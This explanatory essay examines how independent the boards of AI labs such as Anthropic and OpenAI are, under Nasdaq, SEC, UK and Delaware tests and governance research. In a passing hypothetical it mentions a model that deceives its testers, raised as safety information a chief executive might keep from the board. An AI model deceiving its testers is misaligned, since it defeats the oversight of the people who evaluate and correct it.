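# Board independence at AI labs: executives, investor representatives and trust-appointed directors

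## What a board does and how AI labs choose its members

A board of directors oversees a company and can hire and dismiss its chief executive. Most boards include both employees and outsiders, and shareholders count on the outsiders to overrule the insiders when necessary. Some companies that build the most capable AI systems choose their directors in unusual ways. The board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes executives, an investor representative, and directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints the directors. Observers disagree about whether such boards are independent.

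In *The Checklist* (2024), a personal account of what an AI developer would have to get right, Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote about the role of the company's board. He wrote that it signs off on releases of new frontier models and provides "independent perspective" on key safety decisions from people who had not developed or carried out the company's plans. In September 2024, a critic called this misleading, arguing that the board consisted of "two executives, one investor, and one other guy" and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, obviously did have a hand in the plans. The other three directors were his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps, according to the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

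One participant in the same discussion replied that in November 2024 the Trust would have the right to fill three of five seats, with the chief executive and one investor representative in the other two. The participant thought it seemed reasonable to call that board independent, even if the chief executive alone was not. The response was that the Trust had been slow to use its seats so far and might give one to an insider such as Daniela Amodei.

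The critic judged the directors' independence by the jobs they held, while the person who replied judged it by who had appointed them. People use the word "independent" in both senses, and neither side disputed who sat on the board.

### What a board decides

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. As Anthropic explained when it announced the Trust, they elect directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive and other leaders hire and manage the staff. At start-ups funded by venture capital, the board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets, pay and stock options, and advises on long-run strategy, including a sale of the company (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Directors do this part-time, and much of what they know about the company comes from the executives they oversee.

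A board can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, without the shareholders' agreement or the executive's presence. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board and took no part in the meeting. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman quit the same day.

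The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new research lab, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. By 22 November, as Fan and Nguyen recount, both had their jobs back and OpenAI had a new board of three, with Adam D'Angelo the only member remaining from the old one. The old directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout, but they had no way to keep the company running without its staff.

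The power to dismiss a chief executive belongs to the directors, not to whoever elects them. Anthropic's Trust, for instance, can only elect and remove directors, who would then have to dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's registration statement.

### How share classes fill the seats

A company's charter, the document that legally creates it, can divide its shares into classes with different rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of the profits or of the proceeds of a sale. A charter can grant economic rights without voting rights, or voting rights without economic rights. It can also reserve particular board seats for particular classes, so that the holders of one class vote on some seats but not others.

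Venture capital made this kind of arrangement common. Funds that back a start-up usually take preferred shares, which pay out before common shares if someone buys the company. These shares often also let the funds elect one or two directors and veto certain major steps. Start-ups are risky investments, and a board seat is one of the more concrete ways to reduce that risk. Fan and Nguyen note that the funds can end up controlling the board if together they hold most of the votes.

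Anthropic built its board the same way, but added seats filled by the Trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who chose the director for each of the seven seats as of early October 2026, shortly before the company went public. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred shares had elected Razavi. The Trust controlled the other four seats and had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to three of them. The fourth had been empty since Kreps resigned in May. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but loops could assign Liddell to a Trust seat only by elimination.

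The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors; the founders also own shares of this class | One vote per share on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
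| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

"General matters" include the election of every director outside the Trust's seats. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined in those elections, but their votes do not count when the Trust fills its own seats. The founders can therefore hold a majority of the shareholder vote while the Trust chooses a majority of the board.

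### Three kinds of director

An executive director also works in the company's management, as Dario and Daniela Amodei do. An investor representative is elected by a class of investors and is often a partner in one of the investing funds. Razavi held that seat at Anthropic. A trust-appointed director, such as Narasimhan, is elected by a trust that has voting rights but no economic interest in the company. The trustees who elect these directors are not automatically directors themselves.

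One person can fit two of these labels, because "executive" describes a director's job, while "investor representative" and "trust-appointed" describe who chose the director. If the Trust had given Daniela Amodei a seat, as in the 2024 rejoinder's hypothetical, she would have been both an executive director and a trust-appointed director. A director chosen by the Trust is therefore not necessarily independent of management.

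### Duties and the public benefit corporation

Directors owe the same legal duties, called fiduciary duties, whoever elected them. In Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, the two main ones are care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. An investor representative owes these duties to the company and all its stockholders, so she cannot lawfully use her board seat to put her fund's interests ahead of theirs. Likewise, a trust-appointed director is not the Trust's delegate.

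Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic observed in its announcement, and directors often take part of their pay in shares. All the main ways of holding a board accountable therefore push it towards the stockholders' financial interests, whatever the directors privately think about customers or the public.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has described the arrangement as giving its board "legal latitude", whereas Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls it a requirement. I think both descriptions are fair, since the statute seems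 to require directors to weigh all three considerations but let them decide how much weight each gets.

Public benefit corporation status lets directors consider a wider range of interests, but it doesn't give any more people the power to make them do so. A member of the public harmed by a released model has no vote on any director. Anthropic said it created the Trust because of this gap. Axios expected some investors to discount the stock because of the company's status. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a draft of the prospectus, which cautions that the corporate setup could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests.

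At an AI lab, such a conflict is most likely to arise when the board decides whether to delay or withhold a model. Doing so can cost executives and investors a great deal of money, and some of them sit on the board.

### Independent of whom?

A claim that a director is independent is incomplete if it leaves out whom the director is independent of. At an AI lab, four relationships matter most.

People who call a director independent usually mean independent of management. A director who works under the chief executive, or relies on him for income, has a reason not to oppose him. Family ties matter too. Daniela Amodei is a senior executive at Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive.

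A director who is independent of management may not be independent of investors. A fund partner, for example, may have no ties to management and still answer to people who want a return on their money.

A director's independence also depends on who appointed her, since whoever can remove her or decline to reappoint her has some hold over her. The body that formally appoints a director may not have chosen her. One participant in the online debate about Anthropic argued that, without evidence to the contrary, outsiders should assume that the chief executive of any organization basically selected its board. That is probably too strong as a general rule, but it is a good reason to find out who proposed a candidate as well as who voted for her.

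The last relationship is the director's own financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that Dario Amodei held about 240.6 million Class A shares before the offering, while Hastings, the lead independent director, held 9,410 through restricted stock units, a form of pay in shares. Amodei's holding was roughly 25,000 times larger. A donor-advised fund that Hastings established had also expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. Money in such a fund is committed to charity, so a rise in the share price would not enrich him directly, though he might still care about it.

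Another participant in the debate thought personal incentives were unhelpful for predicting how a board will behave. This may well be right, since people do vote against their own interests. But a director's shareholding is still worth knowing, because it shows how much money a given vote would cost her.

A hypothetical board of five illustrates the differences. The chief executive is a founder with a large shareholding. A fund partner represents the preferred shareholders and receives part of her fund's profits. A trust elected a retired judge, who is paid in cash, and a scientist, who is paid in shares. The fifth director, a retired retailer, has never worked for the company and is paid in cash, but the founders, who run the company, hold most of the common votes and can vote him out at the next election.

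| Director | Independent of management? | Of investors? | Of the appointing body? | Of own financial stake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fund partner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scientist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Retailer | No | Yes | No | Yes |

This board has three directors who are independent of management, four who are independent of investors, two who have no financial stake in the company and none who are independent of the body that appointed them. The yes-or-no entries are crude because they ignore differences of degree. A scientist with a few hundred shares would be much closer financially to the judge than to the chief executive.

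Whether the fund partner is independent depends on what the board is deciding. She can vote as she sees fit on dismissing a chief executive who has misled the board, because she owes him nothing. But if the board is deciding whether to hold back a finished model for six months while staff run more safety tests, she and her fund lose money if she votes yes. The retailer would lose nothing personally from the delay, but he could lose his seat if he voted against the chief executive.

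### Formal independence and independence in fact

Formal independence means meeting the written criteria of a stock exchange, a code or a statute, which mostly concern things an outsider can check, such as employment, payments and family relationships. Independence in fact means being able and willing to decide against a given party's wishes. It is much harder to observe because most board votes don't test it.

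A director can have no ties to a company and still depend on its management's judgment. One of the critics in the 2024 discussion expected Anthropic's leadership to control the board in practice by persuading directors to defer to experts who already agreed with the leadership. On this argument, even a director with no ties to anyone is a weak check if she has no settled views about AI safety and has to rely on management's. The argument is a prediction, but it describes a kind of dependence that a list of directors' jobs and shareholdings would not reveal.

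A director who isn't independent of management can still oppose the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when he sat on the board that dismissed Altman, so he would fail any ordinary test of independence from management. Yet in one account that Fan and Nguyen cite, he and his allies were defending the nonprofit mission in a board quarrel with Altman and Brockman.

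## How law and stock-exchange rules test a director's independence

A Nasdaq-listed company must decide which of its directors are independent before any dispute arises, and the label applies to every vote they cast. In Delaware, a judge considers a director's independence after a shareholder has sued, and only for the decision in dispute. The same person can pass one test and fail the other. British rules also differ in how they treat directors who represent large shareholders.

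### Nasdaq's general test

Nasdaq requires most companies on its exchange to have a majority of independent directors. Its definition, Rule 5605(a)(2), excludes executives and other employees, along with anyone whose relationship with the company would, in the board's opinion, interfere with independent judgment. A director also fails, whatever the board thinks, in any of these cases:

- The company employed the director at any time in the past three years.
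- A family member is an executive officer of the company, or was one in the past three years.
- The director or a family member accepted more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve consecutive months of the past three years. Pay for serving on the board does not count, and neither do a relative's wages from a job below executive rank.
- The director or a family member is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organization that does business with the company, and payments in the current or any of the past three fiscal years exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more.
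- The director or a family member is an executive officer of another company, and one of the listed company's executive officers sat on that company's compensation committee in the past three years.
- The director or a family member is a partner in the company's outside auditor, or worked on the company's audit in the past three years.

"Family member" covers spouses, parents, children, siblings, most in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, apart from domestic employees. Daniela Amodei therefore fails the independence test on two grounds, as an executive and as the chief executive's sister. If she left the company, the bar on former employees would stop applying to her after three years, but the family bar would last while her brother ran the company and for three years afterwards.

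A professor who receives $108,000 a year for advising the company is within the payment limit, but she would fail the test if she received $132,000. The limit doesn't apply to board pay, so a director who receives $400,000 a year in shares for serving on the board can still qualify as independent.

Under Nasdaq's commentary on the rule, owning shares does not by itself prevent a director from being found independent. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule, and its commentary explains that the concern is independence from management. A director with a large shareholding has more reason than most to object if managers waste the company's money.

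### The stricter test for audit committees

A company's audit committee oversees its accounts and its outside auditor. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then adopted Rule 10A-3, which binds every American exchange. The rule is published as *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

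Audit committee members may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company beyond their pay as directors. The $120,000 allowance in Nasdaq's general test does not apply, so a professor who passes that test while receiving $9,000 a month in fees could not sit on the audit committee.

A member also may not be an "affiliated person" of the company, which means someone who controls it, someone it controls, or someone under the same control. Anyone who holds no more than 10% of any class of voting shares, and is not an executive officer, falls outside the definition. Holding more than 10% does not automatically make someone an affiliate, but the board then has to judge from the facts whether the holder has control. If a fund is an affiliate, its general partners and executive officers are too.

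The 10% limit applies to each class of voting stock separately, so a fund that owns 4% of a company's shares could still lose the automatic protection if it owns more than 10% of one class.

### What a controlled company can skip

If one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, Nasdaq treats the listed company as controlled. Rule 5615(c) then exempts the company from having to maintain a majority of independent directors, fill its compensation committee with independent directors, and give independent directors control over nominations. Anthropic can use the exemption because its founders hold 50.1% of the general votes. Nasdaq justifies the exemption by saying that a majority holder has the right to choose directors and decide matters such as executive pay.

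A controlled company must still follow the audit committee rule, and its independent directors must still meet regularly without management. Since the audit committee needs at least three independent members, a controlled company with a board of nine could fill the other six seats with executives and still comply once its committee was complete. The exemption allows more executives on the board, but they still don't count as independent directors.

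Nasdaq ordinarily requires independent directors to select or recommend board nominees, but it makes another exception where a third party has the legal right to nominate a director. A trust with that right can choose its nominee without the independent directors' approval, even if no one controls the company.

### The UK Code and large shareholders

The UK Corporate Governance Code, published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a regulator, covers many of the same relationships with different limits. The current edition, the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, has applied since 1 January 2025. It is a useful comparison because it treats investor representatives so differently, though it does not bind an American company listed on Nasdaq.

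Provision 10 lists circumstances that are likely to impair a non-executive director's independence, or could appear to:

- employment by the company or its group in the past five years;
- a material business relationship with the company in the past three years;
- pay beyond a director's fee, or participation in share options, performance-related pay or the company pension scheme;
- close family ties with the company's advisers, directors or senior employees;
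- cross-directorships or other significant links with fellow directors;
- representing a significant shareholder;
- more than nine years on the board.

A board can still call such a director independent if it explains why. Under this "comply or explain" approach, companies follow the provisions or give reasons for departing from them (White & Case, 2024). The Code expects at least half the board, excluding the chair, to be independent non-executives.

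Nasdaq's rules have no equivalent to the Code's entries on significant shareholders and long service. The shareholder entry makes sense if the concern is that a large shareholder will use the board to benefit itself at the expense of smaller ones. For example, a fund partner on the board may favor selling the company at a time that suits her fund. The Code sets no percentage for "significant", so boards have some discretion over whom the entry covers.

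### How Delaware judges decide

Delaware judges consider whether a particular director could decide a particular matter impartially. The issue often comes up when a shareholder wants to sue a director or officer on the company's behalf. Because the board normally controls the company's lawsuits, the shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless.

*Ayers v. Foley* (Will, 2026), a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, sets out the current test, which a judge applies to each director separately. A director cannot fairly consider the shareholder's request if she received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone in either position. The shareholder may sue without first asking the board if at least half the directors fall into at least one of these groups.

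*In re Oracle* (2003) is the best-known example of how far an inquiry into independence can go. Shareholders accused four Oracle directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling stock in early 2001 while knowing the company would miss its earnings forecast. The board gave two newer directors the power to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Both were tenured professors at Stanford, and neither relied on the accused directors for a living. They investigated at length and recommended dropping the case.

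The judge, Leo Strine, refused to end the lawsuit. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the two investigators. Another was a Stanford graduate and a major donor to the university, and Ellison had made large donations and discussed bigger ones. Strine thought that friendship, loyalty and standing in a shared institution could sway people as money does. The investigators had to prove their independence, and they had not removed his doubts. Their conclusion may still have been right, since Strine ruled for the remaining defendants on the merits in 2004.

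*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the independence of W.J. Rankin, a director and former employee of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder accused the directors of failing to oversee food safety. He was one director short of showing that the board could not fairly consider a suit, and the director in doubt was Rankin. Rankin had started at Blue Bell as an assistant to the chief executive's father and had risen to chief financial officer before retiring. The chief executive's family had also led a fundraising campaign that put Rankin's name on a building at a local college.

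The lower court judged Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether Kruse should also chair the board. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that voting to divide the two jobs was a much smaller step than voting to sue a man whose family had made Rankin's career. This reasoning also exposes a weakness in fixed look-back periods, because a former employee may be as grateful three years after leaving the payroll as before.

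Under this approach, a court can consider almost any relationship, but nobody knows whether a director counts as independent until a judge rules. The outcome also depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Strine required the Oracle professors to show that they were independent, whereas a shareholder trying to bypass a board ordinarily has to show that its members are not.

### The 2025 amendment to section 144

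In March 2025 Delaware tied its law more closely to the exchanges' rules. The governor signed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on 25 March, the day the state's House passed it, according to Plural Policy's legislative record, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025). The bill rewrote section 144 of the state's corporate law, which covers transactions in which a director, officer or controlling stockholder has a personal interest. If disinterested directors or stockholders approve such a transaction in the required way, nobody can win damages merely because of the conflict.

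The new section defines a disinterested director as someone who is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with a person who does. Subsection (d)(2), in the text that Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces, then creates a presumption for directors of listed companies. It works as follows:

1. The board determines that a director meets the exchange's criteria for independence from the company.
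2. If the transaction involves a controlling stockholder, the board also applies those criteria as though that stockholder were the company. It would check, for example, whether the stockholder had employed the director in the past three years.
3. The law then presumes that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party.
4. A shareholder can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship.

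Under subsection (d)(3), that an interested person designated, nominated or voted for a director is not "of itself" evidence against the director's independence. *New Day, New Rules* (2026), a guide to the amendment by the law firm Skadden, stresses that the presumption survives such a nomination. Because of the words "of itself", a shareholder can still cite the nomination alongside other facts. Delaware's Supreme Court had already observed in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) that people usually become directors because those with the votes choose them.

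The definition of a controlling stockholder covers anyone with most of the votes in general elections of directors, and also anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board. Read literally, it may give Anthropic two controlling stockholders at once, because the founders seem to meet the first description and the Trust the second.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. It rejected challenges to the protections for conflicted transactions and to their retroactive effect (Perla, Smith and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026). The new rules apply to earlier transactions, except in lawsuits begun before 17 February 2025 (Sidley, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026).

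No Delaware court had interpreted the presumption until June 2026, when Will decided *Ayers v. Foley*. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had granted its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in stock over three years. The shareholder who objected needed to disqualify six of the eleven directors. Foley counted as one, and the shareholder conceded that five others were independent, so he had to disqualify all five who remained.

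The shareholder failed on three of them. All three had served with Foley on the boards of his other companies and owned small stakes alongside him in the Vegas Golden Knights, a hockey team. Two had also invested with him in European soccer clubs. Will found that the shareholder had not shown why the fees mattered to successful professionals, or how the investments gave Foley any power over them. She read "substantial" to mean important rather than numerous, so a long list of minor ties would not be enough. She also held that the presumption applies to a judge's decision on whether a shareholder may bypass the board, as well as to the protections in section 144 itself.

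It is hard to tell how much difference the presumption made, because Will thought the argument about the hockey team would have failed under the older standard too. A closer case, with a lucrative joint investment or a lifelong friendship, would be a better test.

The directors were less successful in defending their own pay. Each outside director had received a special stock grant of $100,000, and the presumption does not cover parties to the transaction. Will allowed a claim for breach of duty to proceed against those who approved the pay, and a claim to recover it from every defendant who received it.

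Judges still apply the old approach to older cases. In January 2026 a different judge refused to end a suit against directors of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase because one of the two directors on an investigating committee had close enough connections to a defendant to put his independence in question (A&O Shearman, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate*). The case number dates the suit to 2023, before the cutoff. It is less clear how the presumption would work in a new case of this kind, where the committee traditionally has to prove its own independence.

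### Three directors under every test

Suppose that a Delaware company listed on Nasdaq has these three directors:

- The executive is its chief operating officer and reports to the chief executive.
- The fund partner is a general partner of a fund that owns exactly 10% of the company's only class of ordinary voting shares. She takes no pay from the company.
- The trust appointee is a scientist. A trust that holds votes but no economic interest elected her, and the company pays her $300,000 a year in ordinary shares for her work on the board.

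None of the directors has any other tie to the company or to one another. The Delaware rows in the table show the likely answer for three decisions, without applying the new presumption.

| Test | Executive | Fund partner | Trust appointee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq's general rule | No | Yes, unless the board sees a problem | Yes, unless the board sees a problem |
| Audit committee rule | No | Yes, but uncertain above 10% | Yes |
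| UK Code | No | No, unless the board explains otherwise | Probably |
| Delaware: suing the chief executive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware: selling new shares to the fund | Probably | No | Yes |
| Delaware: setting outside directors' pay | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Section 144 presumption | No | Yes | Yes, but not for her own pay |

The controlled-company exemption has no row because it changes how many independent directors a company needs, not who qualifies.

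The tests disagree most about the fund partner. She passes Nasdaq's test because she does not depend on management, but fails the UK Code's because she represents a large shareholder. In Delaware, she could judge the chief executive but not a sale of shares to her own fund. Delaware judges have also treated fund partners as conflicted over the sale of a whole company, as in *Trados*. The section 144 presumption would initially favor her even if her fund were the buyer, because the fund, not she, would be the party to the deal. But her share of the fund's profits should be enough to rebut the presumption.

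The trust-appointed director does well on almost every test of independence. Her shares don't count against her under Nasdaq's rules because she earns them as a director. Under the UK Code, options or performance-related pay would count against her, though ordinary shares probably would not. It is harder to decide whether she "represents a significant shareholder". The trust has great voting power but no money at stake, and she doesn't have to follow its instructions once she is on the board. A British board could defend either answer if it gave its reasons.

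Even the chief executive could well be disinterested in the sale of shares to the fund if he has no personal interest in it. Nasdaq would still classify him as not independent, because its classification applies for all purposes.

For an AI lab, the larger omission is that Section 144 does not count a benefit or loss that falls on stockholders generally as a material interest. If the board held back a model for safety tests and the share price fell, the fund would lose money in the same way as other stockholders, so the fund partner would have no legal conflict.

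The American tests largely assume that directors should want what shareholders want, and they check for reasons a director might not. The UK Code also protects small shareholders from large ones. None of these tests identifies directors who could put the public ahead of shareholders as a whole, which a public benefit corporation sometimes needs its directors to do.

### Does formal independence predict anything?

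Most research on the subject has measured financial results. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black published one of the main studies, *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, in 2002. They scored each board at more than 900 of the largest American public companies by subtracting the proportion of insiders from the proportion of independent directors. A board of ten with six independent directors, three executives and one former employee would score 0.6 minus 0.3, or 0.3. They compared the scores with several years of stock returns, profits relative to assets, sales relative to assets, and Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets.

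Bhagat and Black found that companies with more independent boards did no better than others. They also found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors afterwards, which could make such boards look bad even when they help. They tried to correct for this by estimating the effect of independence on performance and the reverse effect together, and still found no benefit.

Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas dealt with this problem better in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). The reforms of the early 2000s required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to change their boards. The researchers used this difference to separate changes in board membership caused by the reforms between 2000 and 2005 from those caused by the companies' own troubles.

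They also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company. Their index combined the number of stock analysts who followed the company, how much the analysts' earnings forecasts differed from one another, and how wrong the forecasts were. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at companies that were hard to learn about. The average effect across all companies was not distinguishable from zero. Bhagat and Black's result may therefore reflect two real effects that cancel out.

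The index measures how well outsiders can forecast earnings, so it is a limited guide to how well outside directors can oversee AI labs, where much of the important evidence is technical and belongs to the company. A large listed lab may attract dozens of analysts and score as easy to understand, even though none of them can tell whether its safety tests were adequate. For a decision about releasing a model, it matters more how hard that technical knowledge is to get, and a director with her own expertise or advisers could get it more easily.

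Both studies also measured success by profit and market value. A director who stops a dangerous release may reduce both, at least for a time, and so would be counted as a failure. The studies are good evidence against assuming that companies do better when their directors are classed as independent, but they offer very little evidence on whether independent directors are more willing to give up profit for safety.

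### The argument that independence is a fiction

In *The Independence Illusion*, Jack Resnick, a law student at Stanford, goes much further. He argues that better criteria would not help because the way directors are chosen rules out real independence. Directors belong to a small social world and usually need management's approval to get a seat, so they end up monitoring people they know and like. On his account, the legal tests certify an independence that cannot exist, and judges are inconsistent about which friendships matter.

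In one of his examples, the board of Jack Dorsey's company Block agreed to pay about $300 million for a struggling music service owned by Dorsey's friend Jay-Z. A judge called it a terrible business decision but dismissed the shareholders' suit. The friendship in this example was between Dorsey and the seller, so it does not show that the directors who approved the purchase were too close to Dorsey to refuse him.

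In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the court doubted the independence of three directors of the games company Zynga. One of them and her husband owned an airplane with Zynga's founder, Mark Pincus. The other two were partners in a venture firm that held about 9% of Zynga, and the court doubted them partly because Zynga's own board had not classed them as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Resnick also misdescribes this case, which he uses to show how arbitrary judges are. He attributes the ruling to the airplane alone and says that two directors owned it with Pincus.

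His other cases are more consistent than he acknowledges. Judges found directors too close to a friend when they also depended on him financially or shared investments worth a billion dollars, but not when they merely moved in the same social circles. *Oracle* fits this pattern less well, but there the directors had the burden of proving their independence.

Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim tested the effect of social ties more directly in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009). They studied Fortune 100 companies and looked for things directors had in common with the chief executive, such as a university, military service or a home region. By the usual criteria, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when the researchers also considered social ties. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied the pay more closely to results and were more likely to replace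 them when the company did badly.

These findings support Resnick's complaint that the formal tests miss ties that affect how directors behave, but they count against his claim that independence is impossible. If every director were hopelessly compromised, boards with fewer social ties should not have acted differently. The study suggests that independence comes in degrees, though it does not prove that the ties caused the difference, since a powerful chief executive might get both a friendly board and higher pay.

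Resnick's point about selection is harder to dismiss, though it would be much weaker if a trust found its own candidates than if it accepted names from management. None of the tests above requires a company to show which happened.

He ends with a proposal by the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li to seat AI systems as independent directors, since software has no friends on the board and no career to protect. He answers the objection that such a system would inherit its designers' biases by arguing that people can audit and correct an algorithm, which they can't do with a friendship. This reply is least convincing at an AI lab, because the company that the director supervises might also have built it.

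## Executives and founders on the board

Executive directors usually know a company far better than outside directors do. At Anthropic in late 2025, both the chief technology officer and the chief architect reported to Daniela Amodei, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). If engineers found something alarming in a new model, she would probably hear about it long before a director with a full-time job elsewhere. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that adding outside directors harmed companies that were hard to learn about, which is where an insider's knowledge should be most useful.

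The drawback is that executives help judge their own work. By the time a board decides whether to release a model, its executive members have spent months and a great deal of money building it, and they have probably recommended the release.

Executives can brief the board without having a seat or a vote. A seat matters more for a second executive, who can hear what the chief executive tells the directors and correct it. This helps only if that executive is willing to oppose the chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever was at OpenAI.

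### What a chief executive tells the board

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that shareholders can do better with a board that is somewhat loyal to management. In their mathematical model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive and depends on him for information. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors also learn enough to interfere with plans he wants to keep. A more independent board interferes more, so he may tell it less. Shareholders can then lose more from poorer advice than they gain from closer monitoring.

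Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chief executive values the board's advice on a problem at 10 and control of the decision at 30. If he tells a friendly board about the problem, it will take the decision away from him one time in five. His expected loss is 6, which is less than the advice is worth, so he tells the board. A stricter board will take the decision away three times in five. His expected loss is then 18, which is more than the advice is worth, so he keeps quiet.

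If the problem is instead a worrying safety test result, and the directors know little about AI, their advice might be worth only 2 to the chief executive. He won't tell either board, because he would lose 6 even by telling the friendly one. AI labs may often be in this position. A chief executive has an obvious reason to ask Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, about running a fast-growing company, but a less obvious one to ask him about a model that deceives its testers.

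The argument also depends on the chief executive disliking interference. A chief executive who is worried about a model may want the board to look closely at it, and would then speak freely to a strict board. But the board's power to overrule him matters most when he doesn't want the board to interfere.

Even if a friendly board hears more about safety, it may be less likely to act on the information. Adams and Ferreira asked what is best for shareholders, who benefit directly from good advice, but when a model could harm the public, someone has to be prepared to stop its release.

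A lab can reduce the trade-off by giving directors information that doesn't pass through the chief executive, such as test results sent directly by the safety staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the company's registration statement, the blogger thezvi expects Anthropic to carry out its plan for embedded evaluators. If such evaluators reported to the board as well as to management, a board that excluded executives would lose less information.

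Separating advice from monitoring also helps. Adams and Ferreira compared single boards with the two-tier system used in Germany, where a separate supervisory board does the monitoring. Anthropic has one board, but its safety and risk committee consists of two outsiders, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

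Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen examined a different concern in *Co-opted Boards* (2014). They suspected that directors feel loyal to a chief executive who helped choose them, even if those directors pass every formal test of independence. They classed directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office as "co-opted", and measured the proportion of co-opted directors on each board. A second measure gave more weight to co-opted directors who had served longer.

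The researchers studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On more co-opted boards, where more of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. They were also paid more, though their pay was not more closely tied to performance, and their companies invested more. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive predicted the strength of monitoring better than the usual measure, the share of independent directors.

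A chief executive who stays in office a long time will naturally have a more co-opted board, and he may have stayed because he was good at the job. Coles, Daniel and Naveen controlled for time in office, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also had to use a director's arrival date as a stand-in for the chief executive's influence over the appointment.

That substitute does not work at Anthropic. Dario Amodei has led the company since its founding, so nobody joined the board before he took charge. The measure would therefore be at or near its maximum, and Hastings and Daniela Amodei would count as equally co-opted. Almost any company that a founder still runs would also score at or near the maximum.

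When a trust elects a lab's directors, asking who proposed each candidate would be more useful than asking whether each director is formally independent. Suppose a trust elects four of a lab's seven directors. Management suggested three of the four, and the trustees found the other themselves. All four might count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, but the trustees selected only one without the chief executive's involvement.

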